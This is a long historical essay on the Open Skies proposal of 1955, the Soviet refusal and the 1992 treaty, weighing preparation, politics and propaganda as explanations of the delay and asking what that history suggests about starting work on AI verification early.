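# Open Skies, from its rejection in 1955 to the treaty of 1992, and what the delay says about preparing AI verification

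## What Open Skies was, from offer to treaty

Open Skies is the idea that rival states should let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory, so that none can easily prepare an attack unseen. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the Soviet Union at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, but Moscow turned it down. After President George H. W. Bush revived the idea, 24 states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Membership later rose to 34, and the members had flown 1,426 observation flights over one another since 2002, according to *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019). The United States and Russia have since left, and the treaty continues among the remaining 32 states.

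### The fear of surprise attack

In 1955 the danger to the United States came from bombers, since intercontinental missiles were still in development. The United States also relied on Strategic Air Command's bombers to retaliate, and a surprise attack on their bases might destroy them on the ground. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, discussed this two weeks after Geneva. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the members called the command's security "so vital" that they wanted an early briefing on how vulnerable it was. Eisenhower assumed that Soviet planners would hit the American bomber force first, just as American planners meant to hit theirs. If both sides plan that way, whoever strikes second may have little left to strike with, so each has reason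 to fear that the other will strike first.

Eisenhower had already asked a group of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study the problem. By MIT's own account, 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations in about five months, and on 14 February 1955 they delivered a 190-page report on the threat of surprise attack. They concluded that the United States had a clear lead in offensive power but was too vulnerable to surprise. They expected that within a decade an attack by either side would destroy both. According to the historian Will Hitchcock, many Americans still had Pearl Harbor in mind. Killian's group briefed the National Security Council on 17 March. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) lists among the attendees Nelson Rockefeller, a special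 assistant to the president, who three months later assembled the experts behind the Open Skies proposal.

On 1 July 1955, three weeks before the offer, the American intelligence agencies quantified the danger in the CIA's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US Through Mid-1958* (1955). They distinguished general warning (signs that Soviet forces were getting ready) from specific warning (notice of threatening air activity before the bombers reached the North American radar line).

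| Soviet attack | Bombers launched | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort, 1955 | about 950 | 15 to 30 days | 18 to 24 hours |
| Surprise attack by a major effort, 1955 | about 450 | several days, if analysts spotted the preparations | 18 to 24 hours, on the same condition |
| Smaller attack under extraordinary secrecy, 1955 | about 250 | no figure | little or none |
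| Maximum effort, 1958 | about 1,100 | possibly few signs | 12 to 18 hours |

The row with 250 bombers is frightening, but the analysts thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to choose general war deliberately before mid-1958. They saw more danger in a local crisis getting out of control. Surprise attack still dominated planning because it would have been ruinous and hard to detect in advance.

The same estimate also bears on how much aerial photography could have done. If analysts missed the bombers moving to their forward bases, only almost continuous reconnaissance of those bases could still give warning, and delays in processing the pictures might cut that warning to a few hours or nothing. Pictures showing that bombers were ready also could not prove an intention to attack. Occasional flights would have helped most against large attacks, which took days or months to prepare. They could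 also have settled whether the forward bases could handle 250 bombers, which the analysts had to guess.

### An open country and a closed one

That guess was typical. The analysts listed 11 bases in the Soviet Arctic and Far East from which bombers might set out, but admitted they lacked the evidence to say firmly what any of the bases could do. Edwin Land, co-founder of Polaroid, ran the intelligence side of Killian's study. He told Killian that his panel had interviewed the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence and come away worried, because the officers could not answer its questions.

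Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, described the cause in secret testimony to senators five years later (Dulles, 1960, *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*). He told them that the Soviet Union was "a closed society" that closed large areas to outsiders and hid its bombers, missiles and submarines as far as it physically could. Spies and defectors supplied valuable information, but not enough to rule out an attack from bases that the agency had never found. He said that in 1955 and 1956 the Soviet bomber, missile and nuclear weapons programmes were all advancing, and the United States did not know enough about them.

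A Soviet officer in Washington could gather information more easily. Eisenhower pointed out in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the Events in Paris* (1960) that anyone could buy maps and aerial photographs of American cities, dams, factories and roads, and that Soviet attachés regularly collected them. When Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev toured the country in 1959, his train passed within a few hundred feet of an operational intercontinental missile, in plain view from his window. Secretary of State Christian Herter said in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1960) that the Soviet Union had "almost complete access" to the open societies, as well as large spy networks.

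Dulles, Eisenhower and Herter all said these things in May 1960, while they were defending the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down on 1 May. They had every reason to play up Soviet secrecy. But the top-secret estimate of July 1955, written long before anyone had to defend the U-2, shows the same ignorance. It is harder to establish from American speeches how much Moscow had learned about American forces, but there is little doubt that it knew more about them than Washington knew about Soviet forces.

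An equal right to photograph each other's territory would therefore have been worth more to the United States. It stood to learn a great deal that it could not find out openly, and the Soviet Union rather less. This imbalance matters in explaining why Moscow refused.

### The offer and what came after

Eisenhower (1955) proposed in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments. Each would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study.

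The Soviet Union refused Open Skies several times, though people speak of a single refusal. An American chronology, posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD, gives the dates of the exchanges over the next six months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1955 | Rockefeller convenes the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel (the Quantico panel), a group of experts under the economist Walt Rostow |
| 21 July 1955 | Eisenhower makes the Open Skies proposal in Geneva; the Soviet leaders reject it |
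| 30 August 1955 | The United States gives the UN's disarmament subcommittee an outline plan; the Soviet Union rejects it |
| 19 September 1955 | Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, sends Eisenhower his objections |
| 7 October 1955 | The United States offers to extend aerial inspection to other countries, and so to its own bases abroad; the Soviet Union does not accept |
| 16 December 1955 | The UN General Assembly votes 56 to 7 to give priority to Eisenhower's plan and to a Soviet plan for ground inspection |
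| 1 February 1956 | Bulganin declines again |
| 1957 | The United States offers an exchange of ground observers at agreed military installations |
| July 1958 | Eisenhower orders a study to prepare for possible talks on surprise attack |
| May 1960 | The Paris summit collapses over the U-2; Eisenhower calls his 1955 offer "still open" |
| 12 May 1989 | Bush revives the idea and extends it to the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact |
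| 24 March 1992 | 24 states sign the Treaty on Open Skies |
| 1 January 2002 | The treaty enters into force |
| 22 November 2020 | The United States leaves |
| December 2021 | Russia leaves, having announced its intention in January |

The United States kept revising the offer. In October 1955 it extended the offer to other countries, which would have let the Soviets photograph American bases abroad. In 1957 it proposed ground observers, who would not need aircraft. In *Letter From Kistiakowsky to McElroy*, the chemist George Kistiakowsky sent the secretary of defense the results of a preparatory study from 1958 and quoted Eisenhower's instruction to get ready for "possible negotiations on measures to detect and discourage surprise attack."

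Eisenhower tried once more in 1960. He planned to propose in Paris that the United Nations run a system of aerial surveillance, but Khrushchev demanded an apology for the U-2 flights and the summit broke down before it had properly begun. Back in Washington, Eisenhower showed television viewers a photograph of a naval air station in San Diego as a sample of what UN flights could do. It was taken from more than 70,000 feet, and the six-inch-wide lines in the car park were visible.

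After that the table is empty for 29 years.

### Three terms from arms control

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases to confirm that the banned missiles were gone.

A confidence-building measure reduces the fear of attack by making military activity visible, without limiting weapons. The UN resolution of December 1955, as ICAAD's chronology summarises it, already used that term for Eisenhower's plan. The term also fits the treaty of 1992, whose core purpose Bell and Wier describe as guaranteeing photographic evidence of any major military preparations, so that surprise attack becomes less tempting and less frightening.

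Eisenhower hoped that his offer would grow into a system for verifying disarmament. In Geneva he insisted that no disarmament agreement could be sound without inspection covering every part of it, and he called his offer "but a beginning." Four days later, in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People on the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) gave the offer two purposes. The main one was to convince everyone that the West was sincere about peace, and the other was to start an inspection system on which disarmament might eventually rest. Calling the offer a verification scheme is therefore a slight stretch, because there was no limit on arms for the flights to check. Eisenhower was proposing to set up the inspection first and negotiate the limits afterwards.

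National technical means are monitoring tools that a state can use without being granted access by the other side, and the standard example is the photographic satellite. Neither superpower had one in 1955, but both did by 1989, so Bush presented the flights as "complementing satellites", as the Los Angeles Times reported that day in *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal*. Bell and Wier explain that satellites could generally see finer detail than the treaty's cameras, but that an aircraft could choose its route and double back, and gave the country below 24 hours' notice, compared with three or four days for a satellite on its predictable orbit. Many of the smaller members had no comparable satellites of their own.

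In 1955, agreed flights would have given the United States a view of the Soviet interior that it had no other good way of getting. By 1992 the flights supplemented its other sources of information, and much of their value to the United States lay in what they gave its allies.

### How long the delay was

Three different figures for the delay are in circulation, and they are easy to mix up.

| Interval | Length |
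|---|---|
| Offer to revival (July 1955 to May 1989) | just under 34 years |
| Offer to signature (July 1955 to March 1992) | 36 years and 8 months |
| Offer to entry into force (July 1955 to January 2002) | 46 years and 5 months |

The best measure of how long Open Skies lacked a willing partner is the 34 years between 1955 and 1989, when an American president proposed it again. The treaty was signed not quite three years later, with most of that time spent on diplomacy. It took almost ten more years to enter into force because it was waiting for ratifications, with those of Russia and Belarus coming last. The full 46 years therefore include a decade after the Cold War that should not be attributed to it.

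American officials had a proposal for mutual inspection long before any Soviet government would discuss it seriously. Much the same could happen with AI verification, the methods for checking whether states or companies are keeping to agreed limits on the development or use of AI. Researchers can start on these methods now, or wait until governments want an agreement and know what it should limit. Does the history of Open Skies suggest they should start before there is anyone to negotiate with?

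## Three explanations of the long delay

The lesson for AI verification depends on why the delay was so long, and writers on Open Skies disagree about that. On the preparation view, early work kept the idea available until politics allowed a treaty. On the politics view, the treaty came out of political change in Moscow, and the early work made little difference. On the propaganda view, Eisenhower made his offer mainly to win over world opinion, so its refusal is not evidence of whether preparation helps. Few writers hold only one of these views, and some of the evidence for each comes from people who lean towards another.

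### The preparation view

Nobody can predict when a hostile government will become willing to negotiate, or how long it will stay willing. Working out a scheme for mutual inspection takes time, and so does persuading officials at home. A government that starts only when its rival is ready may miss its chance. But if experts have already worked out a plan and a president has publicly proposed it, a later president can take it up quickly. On this view, the work of 1955 achieved little at first but proved useful later.

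Bell and Wier come close to saying this. They describe the agreement of 1992 as one "that Eisenhower imagined and that Bush built", and they treat the years in between as a wait for Eisenhower's vision to be realized. They were defending the treaty against an administration that had begun to question it, and crediting it to two Republican presidents suited that purpose. They also say that the plan was "long-forgotten" when Bush revived it, which fits poorly with the preparation view. Perhaps they mean only that the public had forgotten it. If so, someone in government must have remembered it, and it should be possible to find out who.

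Walt Rostow, who chaired the Quantico panel, published his own account, *Open Skies*, in 1982. According to the publisher's description, Rostow traces the idea from Quantico to Geneva and ends with its importance to later arms control negotiations. He cannot have had the treaty in mind, because Bush's speech was still seven years away. So Rostow, at least, thought the episode mattered even before it led to a treaty, though he had helped to produce the idea and so had a reason to consider it important.

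Another, more general argument is that failed attempts teach negotiators something. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, cites the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958. It collapsed in 1961, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests, and McDonnell thinks the lessons of the failed pause helped to set that limit. He also describes the Treaty on Open Skies as a case of an early failure laying the groundwork for later success. But the test ban came only two years after the pause collapsed, when many of the same people were still in office, whereas over 34 years officials retire and files go into storage.

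Early work on one agreement can also contribute to a different one. *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* (Tal, 2008) traces the development of Eisenhower's offer into a later American plan, drafted by General Lauris Norstad, for an inspection zone covering only Central Europe and the Arctic. West Germany and France blocked that plan, but Tal credits it with a shift from all-or-nothing proposals to smaller steps, which prepared the way for the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If he is right, the work of 1955 would have been worth doing even without a treaty on observation flights, though this would not explain how that treaty came about.

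Whether this history supports preparing early depends largely on what survived from 1955. It may have been only a name and the principle that each side could photograph the other, or it may have been detailed work on aircraft, cameras, routes and the handling of film. If Bush needed only the name and the principle, Eisenhower's speech was as useful to him as a detailed plan would have been. Only the survival of detailed work would give experts much reason to start designing inspections before anyone wants them.

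Even the name may have both helped and hurt the proposal. In October 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* reported that the proposal had received more publicity worldwide than almost any other idea and carried Eisenhower's prestige. The Russians showed no sign of feeling pressure and had grown more hostile over the months. A famous proposal is easy to find again, but its fame can make it harder for the other side to accept in the meantime, because accepting it gives its author a victory.

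The preparation view would be hard to defend if the negotiators of 1989 to 1992 had not drawn on earlier work. It would also lose much of its force if Bush would have proposed something similar without Eisenhower's example. No document can show directly what Bush would have done, but how his advisers came upon the idea would be good evidence. Early work mattered if one of them pulled out an old study, but it mattered much less if they wanted a bold gesture first and only then remembered Eisenhower's.

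### The politics view

Holders of the politics view argue that states build weapons because their aims conflict. A government that expects to need its weapons or its secrets will not bargain them away, and clever drafting cannot remove the conflict. When the conflict eases, agreement becomes possible, and negotiators can work out the details fairly quickly because both governments want them to succeed.

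The strategist Colin Gray took this furthest in *House of Cards* (1992), where he argued that arms control had never worked because it never could. His Arms Control Paradox holds that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in the restraints that might prevent a war. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, sums up the claim as arms control being "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible", although she thinks it remains useful. David Trachtenberg's example in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) is that the United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but does not need them.

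In a 1982 essay reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Gray asked whether the Soviet political system would have to change before anyone could control the arms race. If so, he wrote, one could only be pessimistic. Rostow was writing in the same year, and neither could know that a reforming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would take office in 1985. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) restates the argument that arms control can move forward once political hostility eases. Dodge adds that negotiating "never had any innate power to improve political relations" between Washington and Moscow. If Payne and Dodge are right, offering Open Skies as early as 1955 did not bring agreement any closer.

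This fits the broad history of Open Skies well. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, says that mutual flights were "inconceivable to Soviet leaders" in 1955, and that Bush revived the idea when Gorbachev was trying to open up his country. According to Peter Jones's history of the treaty, *Open Skies* (2014), the Soviet leaders refused in 1955 largely because they feared exposing their weakness.

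The timing of the final agreement fits too. After Bush's speech, two rounds of talks failed, in Ottawa and Budapest. Jones writes that Moscow responded favourably only after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, when opponents of Open Skies lost their posts. By then Bush had been asking for a treaty for two years, so having a proposal ready was not enough. But the American offer had also become fairer, because Bush had forced intelligence officials to give up their attempt to fly far better sensors than other countries had.

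McDonnell tries to identify more precisely which conditions matter. He compares three attempts at nuclear cooperation between the superpowers and asks the same seven questions about each, such as whether both sides saw a common threat and whether American agencies were united. He keeps three factors that varied with success. The first is relative advantage, meaning whether one side would gain on the other. The second is time horizons, meaning whether leaders would give up easy short-term benefits for a distant goal. The third is cheating, meaning whether a party could break the agreement without getting caught. The table shows the test pause twice because its conditions changed while it lasted.

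| Attempt | Relative advantage | Time horizons | Cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies proposal, 1955 | The United States would gain more | Short | Easy to detect | Moscow refused |
| Pause in nuclear testing, 1958 | Experts disagreed about who would gain | Long | Apparently easy to detect | Both sides stopped testing |
| The same pause, by spring 1961 | Washington saw more value in new tests | Short | Easier to hide than experts had thought | Moscow resumed testing in September |
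| Agreement on nuclear sharing in NATO, 1964 to 1966 | Neither side would gain | Long | Easy to detect | Agreement, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The 1955 offer met one of the three conditions. Cheating would have been obvious, because a government could only have broken the deal by turning aircraft away or denying them its airfields. But the United States stood to learn more than the Soviet Union did, and McDonnell thinks both governments came to Geneva looking for quick wins in world opinion.

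McDonnell's study covers only three cases, and he chose his three factors after seeing which ones matched the results. Another analyst could probably find a different set that fits equally well. The study is better evidence about Open Skies than for a general law.

McDonnell's account is also hard to reconcile with the view that design is irrelevant. He says policy-makers can influence all three factors, and he advises them to make inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating, but not so intrusive that they become intelligence-gathering that favours one side. That advice would be pointless if politics settled everything. Someone who holds the politics view strictly has to argue that the imbalance in 1955 came from the difference between an open country and a closed one, and that no choice of cameras or routes could have removed it.

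Gray's paradox is also hard to apply here, because it concerns restraints on weapons and Open Skies restrained none. A government might refuse to scrap bombers but agree to let a rival photograph them, especially if it wanted to prove that it had no plans to attack. Secrecy can be a military asset too, so the paradox may still apply, but that needs a separate argument.

A bigger difficulty for the paradox is that rivals sometimes reach agreements while still hostile. According to McDonnell, the Soviet foreign minister told the Americans in 1966 that Moscow would pursue a non-proliferation treaty despite the war in Vietnam. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. Trachtenberg replies that Moscow signed that treaty to hold back American technology and then went on building offensive missiles. He may be right about Soviet motives.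 But if we dismiss every agreement between enemies as worthless and every agreement between friends as unnecessary, no treaty could be evidence against the paradox.

Satellites raise a different doubt, because they offer a technological explanation for what the politics view attributes to Soviet reform. According to American Heritage, both superpowers flew reconnaissance satellites for decades and came to accept being watched without any formal agreement. This began in the 1960s, long before Gorbachev. Rostow's publisher likewise dates the acceptance of mutual inspection from the arrival of satellite photography. Perhaps Moscow objected less to observation as such than to observation that favoured the Americans. But tolerating satellites it could not easily stop is different from inviting foreign aircraft in. I don't think either point is decisive, but the satellites make it harder to argue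 that Soviet leaders could never have tolerated being photographed.

The strongest evidence against the politics view would be that Moscow objected to features Washington could have changed. The 1956 magazine article contains a hint of this, reporting that the Russians had at one point agreed to make aerial reconnaissance a remote part of the disarmament process before they turned against it. If that was a serious concession, better terms might have kept them talking, but if they were politely putting the matter off, the episode doesn't weaken the politics view.

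### The propaganda view

The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes a forceful case that Eisenhower's arms control policy was mostly for show. His argument in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, an online appendix to one of his books, runs roughly as follows:

1. American defence policy assumed that in a war the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons.
2. The strike had to leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate on a massive scale, so the United States needed to keep its lead for as long as possible.
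3. Moscow would never accept an agreement that locked it into second place.
4. Serious nuclear arms control was therefore out of reach, and the administration generally understood this.
5. It made proposals anyway, because it did not want to offend world opinion.

Trachtenberg thinks Open Skies fits the pattern because it was so one-sided. Eisenhower said that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians", and American officials assumed that Moscow would probably refuse. Trachtenberg also doubts that the flights would have done much against surprise attack. He cites General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, who said that he could mount a surprise attack on Russia however many flights there were.

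Other writers place the offer in a wider campaign. Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006), a history of propaganda under Eisenhower, has a chapter called "The illusory spirit of Geneva". Osgood examines how the superpowers used disarmament talks to compete for international opinion, and he portrays Eisenhower as an activist who believed in psychological warfare. The political scientist James Marquardt extends the point well beyond 1955. He argues that the United States routinely calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, and that this adds to international tension.

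Marc Trachtenberg's evidence that the offer was one-sided is good, but his evidence about motive is weaker. The records he cites for the one-sidedness and the expected refusal run from July 1955 to February 1960, and the one he stresses most is a conversation of May 1957. By then everyone knew that Moscow had refused, and people can easily remember having expected an outcome they already know. LeMay's remark also concerned an American attack, and photographs might still have revealed the long preparations that the CIA expected before a large Soviet attack. Trachtenberg recommends a dissertation by Charles Appleby as the best study of the subject, but notes that Appleby takes Eisenhower's policy much more seriously than he does.

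Eisenhower could expect a refusal, profit from it and still prefer acceptance. McDonnell reads him this way. He thinks Eisenhower surprised the Soviet delegation with the offer partly to gain a public advantage, but would have honored it, and that Soviet acceptance "would have been a true triumph" for him. Jones calls the offer "a valuable propaganda victory", which describes its effect but not Eisenhower's motive.

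John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. An offer that favours its author can therefore still be a real offer. Tal finds that Eisenhower later became willing to make concessions so that Moscow would find American plans easier to accept, which a government that only wanted a refusal would have had little reason to do. Those concessions came years after Geneva, however, so they are better evidence of Eisenhower's motives in 1960 than in 1955.

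The 1989 revival is harder to reconcile with the propaganda view. *Open Skies* (2016), a review of Jones's book, mentions similarities between the motives behind the offers of 1955 and 1989. Bush too wanted to test whether Moscow meant what it said about openness, and a Soviet refusal would have embarrassed Gorbachev. Yet his offer led to a treaty, so the wish to put pressure on the other side cannot by itself explain why the first offer failed and the second succeeded.

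If the 1955 offer was propaganda, there should be little evidence of serious planning or negotiation. Detailed preparations for the flights, made before Geneva, would be strong evidence against this view, because a speech alone would not have required them. So would private attempts to meet Soviet objections, because they would not have influenced public opinion. A hurried draft that left the practical questions for later would fit the view, but it would fit a sincere offer made in haste equally well.

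### Four questions of fact

The three views lead to different expectations about what the record should contain.

| Question | Preparation view | Politics view | Propaganda view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How worked-out was the 1955 offer? | Enough for others to build on later | It hardly matters | Little beyond the speech |
| Why did Moscow refuse? | The offer came too early | Secrecy protected Soviet interests under any design | The terms were lopsided, and Washington expected a refusal |
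| What survived until 1989? | Studies, designs or people who knew them | Perhaps a name, but nothing essential | The memory of a successful public challenge |
| What did the negotiators of 1989 to 1992 use? | Parts of the earlier work | Mostly their own solutions | Eisenhower's name and the public challenge |

The refusal alone is weak evidence, because we would expect it under all three views. Moscow's reasons are more informative, especially any objection that a different offer could have met. The last two questions matter most for separating the preparation view from the politics view. Supporters of both views can agree that no treaty was possible until Soviet politics changed. They disagree about whether the work done in 1955 helped anyone after that change.

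## Was the 1955 offer a worked-out plan?

American officials had been working on inspection for months when Eisenhower spoke in Geneva on 21 July 1955, but there is little sign that any of them had settled how the flights he offered would operate. Two groups contributed to the idea. Nelson Rockefeller's Quantico panel wanted a proposal that would show whether the Russians meant what they said about disarmament, while Harold Stassen, the president's special assistant on disarmament, wanted an inspection system that could serve American policy for years. The offer drew on both groups' ideas but left out most of the detail.

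### What the Quantico panel proposed

On 10 May 1955 the United States, Britain and France invited the Soviet Union to a summit, and Washington had to decide what to say there. Rockefeller gathered his experts at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, and they sent him their report on 10 June. As the word "Vulnerabilities" in the panel's full name suggests, its job was to look for weak points in the Soviet position that the United States could exploit. Inspection was one of many subjects on which the panel recommended proposals, along with East-West trade, foreign travel, radio jamming and Germany. It also recommended steps to strain the alliance between Moscow and Beijing.

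Jane Boulden's article *Open Skies* (1990), which draws on Rostow's book, explains why the members wanted inspection. They had heard that the United States led in most areas of military power but might lose that lead within five years. They also thought no disarmament agreement was worth having without inspection. So they looked for a summit proposal that would test Moscow by asking it to let inspectors in. If Moscow refused, the United States could start a large programme of military spending and development to protect its lead.

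By this reasoning, a refusal would also be useful. The panel therefore had no pressing need for a finished inspection system, because Moscow could fail the test by refusing the offer, before any aircraft flew.

The idea of mutual aerial inspection was older than the panel. Max Millikan of MIT had heard people discuss it at an arms control session in Cambridge, and he suggested it to the panel. In notes to the *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, State Department historians trace Eisenhower's offer to Part IV of the report, which called for "free overflights of aircraft", and Appendix B, which called for a mutual inspection of military installations.

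Boulden gives fuller wording for both agreements. The inspection agreement would have covered installations, weapons and armaments, but set no limits on arms until the two sides knew whether such inspection could work. What the inspectors learned could later be used to design the limits. The overflight agreement would have let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes. To prevent abuse, inspectors at control points would examine and register aircraft making international flights. Each country could still regulate foreign airlines for economic reasons.

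Neither agreement's text provides for cameras. The overflight agreement looks more like a civil aviation treaty than a way to watch an enemy's bomber bases. Millikan had suggested aerial inspection, so the members surely saw the connection, but they did not draft the two parts as one system. Someone still had to assign the inspection to aircraft and add the exchange of blueprints.

Many people in the government read the report, and at least two disliked it. Lt. Col. P. J. Corso wrote to his colleague H. S. Craig on 23 June that the report had many good points, but that "unrealistic proposals" cancelled out most of them (*Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, 1955). His ten objections amount to a charge that the panel did not understand communism. He argued that the Soviets would not give up any land, would never allow a free exchange of information, and could not be trusted to keep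 an agreement.

Corso never mentioned the overflights, so his memo shows how a hard-liner received the report as a whole, but not that anyone had examined the flights and found them unworkable. His point about trust is also an odd objection to inspection, since governments inspect each other because they do not trust each other.

Charles Taquey's *Critique of the Quantico Papers* (1955), written to Craig six days earlier, did mention the flights. Taquey thought a new disarmament proposal had to go beyond technical matters such as inspection, overflights and a conference on fallout, because a purely technical plan would not "captivate the mind of men". He was wrong, given the worldwide publicity the offer later received.

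Taquey was more perceptive about the papers as a plan. He noted that the panel claimed to have produced only a list of tactical moves, not an organised strategy for the summit. He also thought it beneath the dignity of the presidency to make proposals "which we know the enemy will reject". At least one official therefore expected refusals five weeks before Moscow refused anything, although he was writing about the whole package and not about the flights in particular.

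### The work of Stassen's staff

Not everyone credits the Quantico panel with the proposal. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's caption to *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen*, a March 1955 photograph, describes Stassen as "largely responsible for drafting the Open Skies proposal". A caption is weak evidence, but Stassen's claim is reasonable because he reported to the National Security Council on 26 May, two weeks before the Quantico panel finished.

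His report was also more extensive. According to the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*, a collection of documents from that year, it came in three volumes, including supporting papers and charts, and a fourth followed in June. According to a later official summary, the report stressed the danger of surprise attack, the need for effective inspection, and the role that aircraft, scientific instruments and photography should play in it.

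The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Stassen's proposal that the United States stop calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Under his scheme, it would instead try to hold bombers, missiles and other means of delivery at a stable level, and use inspection to warn of a surprise attack.

In one quite ingenious part of the scheme, each country would have to report flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. If inspectors then found an unreported movement, they would have a good sign of hostile intent. This partly solved the problem that pictures of bombers cannot prove an intention to attack, because bombers that should have been somewhere else would be much harder to explain away.

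Stassen had also thought about who should take part. The first phase would include only the United States and the Soviet Union, and he expected that to suffice for five or possibly ten years. Americans and Soviets would sit on the inspection commissions, because he did not want neutral commissions like those used in Korea. Vice President Nixon objected that the system would eventually have to include Communist China, which Washington did not recognise. Stassen replied that this would not be an immediate problem, since the United States would keep its large nuclear force during the first phase and need not worry much if Moscow smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

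Eisenhower wanted to go further in one respect, by giving an international control commission the right to set up radar stations in any country. But the record of the discussion contains nothing about aerial photography, even though the report covered it, so the council apparently did not consider it central to the scheme.

| | Stassen's staff, 26 May | Quantico panel, 10 June | Eisenhower's offer, 21 July |
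|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States and Soviet Union in the first phase | Overflights open to all countries | United States and Soviet Union |
| Main duty | Report military movements in advance and admit inspectors | Open military installations and weapons to inspection | Exchange blueprints and allow photography |
| Use of aircraft | One component of inspection | Free flight for peaceful purposes | Photographing the other country's territory |
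| Limits on arms | Hold means of delivery level | None until inspection had been tried | To follow once an inspection system had proved itself |

The offer resembles Stassen's scheme in its membership and its concern with surprise attack, but it is closer to the Quantico report in putting inspection before any limits. It left out advance notice of military movements, which was probably the best-developed idea in either document.

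Stassen hoped to win over the government's "top two hundred policy-makers" in time for the summit, and Eisenhower asked for the departments' views by 1 July. In June the staff met officials from the CIA, the State and Defense Departments, and the Atomic Energy Commission. The council returned to the subject on 30 June. Three weeks later in Geneva, Eisenhower still described the government's disarmament studies as "continuing".

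### The experts on cameras and the secret aircraft

*The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall 1992) links Stassen's work to Richard Leghorn, an Air Force optics specialist who later founded Itek. In early 1952 Leghorn sat on the Beacon Hill study group, fifteen experts who advised the Air Force on improving reconnaissance aircraft, sensors and the processing of results. Edwin Land, who later led the intelligence side of Killian's study, was also a member. If Leghorn supplied the aerial part of Stassen's scheme, that part had a better technical basis than the Quantico wording. But it is unclear how much he contributed, and nothing in Eisenhower's speech required an optics specialist.

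Unlike most of his advisers, Eisenhower also knew about the U-2, whose development he had approved in November 1954, while Killian's study was still under way. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history, also begins its account of the programme in that year. By the time of the summit, Lockheed's engineers had almost finished the first aircraft, and it flew in August. They expected it to reach more than 70,000 feet, when no known jet fighter could operate above 50,000. According to Hall, Eisenhower told so few people about the U-2 that the National Security Council did not discuss it until 1960.

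The U-2 made a Soviet refusal easier to accept, because Eisenhower could expect to photograph the Soviet Union anyway, as he did from 1956. It also made the offer more practical, since the United States would soon have a very suitable aircraft. Hall adds a legal reason to prefer Soviet consent, since flying over a country without its permission violated international law even if the pilot was safe from fighters. An undated CIA outline on the U-2 programme begins with a heading that pairs the Open Skies proposal with the "Intell. Gap", so its compiler evidently saw the offer and the spy plane as connected.

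Satellites offered another way of looking into the Soviet Union. At its meeting of 26 May, where Stassen presented his report, the council also endorsed a policy for launching a scientific satellite. Hall explains that officials wanted a harmless satellite to establish a right to pass over other countries in space, so that military satellites could follow. Eisenhower was therefore preparing for secret flights and satellites while his advisers designed agreed inspection. Only agreed inspection needed Moscow's consent, which may help explain why nobody had hurried to work out the details.

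### The last days before the speech

Rockefeller had some trouble getting his ideas to the president. On 12 July he left a booklet for Eisenhower, "Psychological Strategy at Geneva", with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Dulles wrote that he glanced through it and found many proposals that conflicted with his department's policy. Dulles told Rockefeller that the secretary of state should be the president's main adviser on foreign affairs, and that he did not want the job on any other terms. Rockefeller was "bewildered" and offered to give up his own post if it had no real role.

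Dulles did not mention aerial inspection in his note, so this quarrel was about who should advise the president. He had more substantial doubts about the plan itself. Boulden reports that he was unsure of its merits and feared that Washington would propose something to suit the moment and later find that it did not serve American interests. He also expected little of the summit. On 16 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955), he advised Eisenhower to remind the British and French leaders that the conference was meant to find "approaches" to difficult problems and leave their substance for later.

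Eisenhower raised the idea of inspection in his opening statement on 18 July but did not yet make an offer. He suggested that governments might begin with dependable ways to inspect each other's military establishments, so that no one could be surprised by a sudden attack or a secret breach of an agreement.

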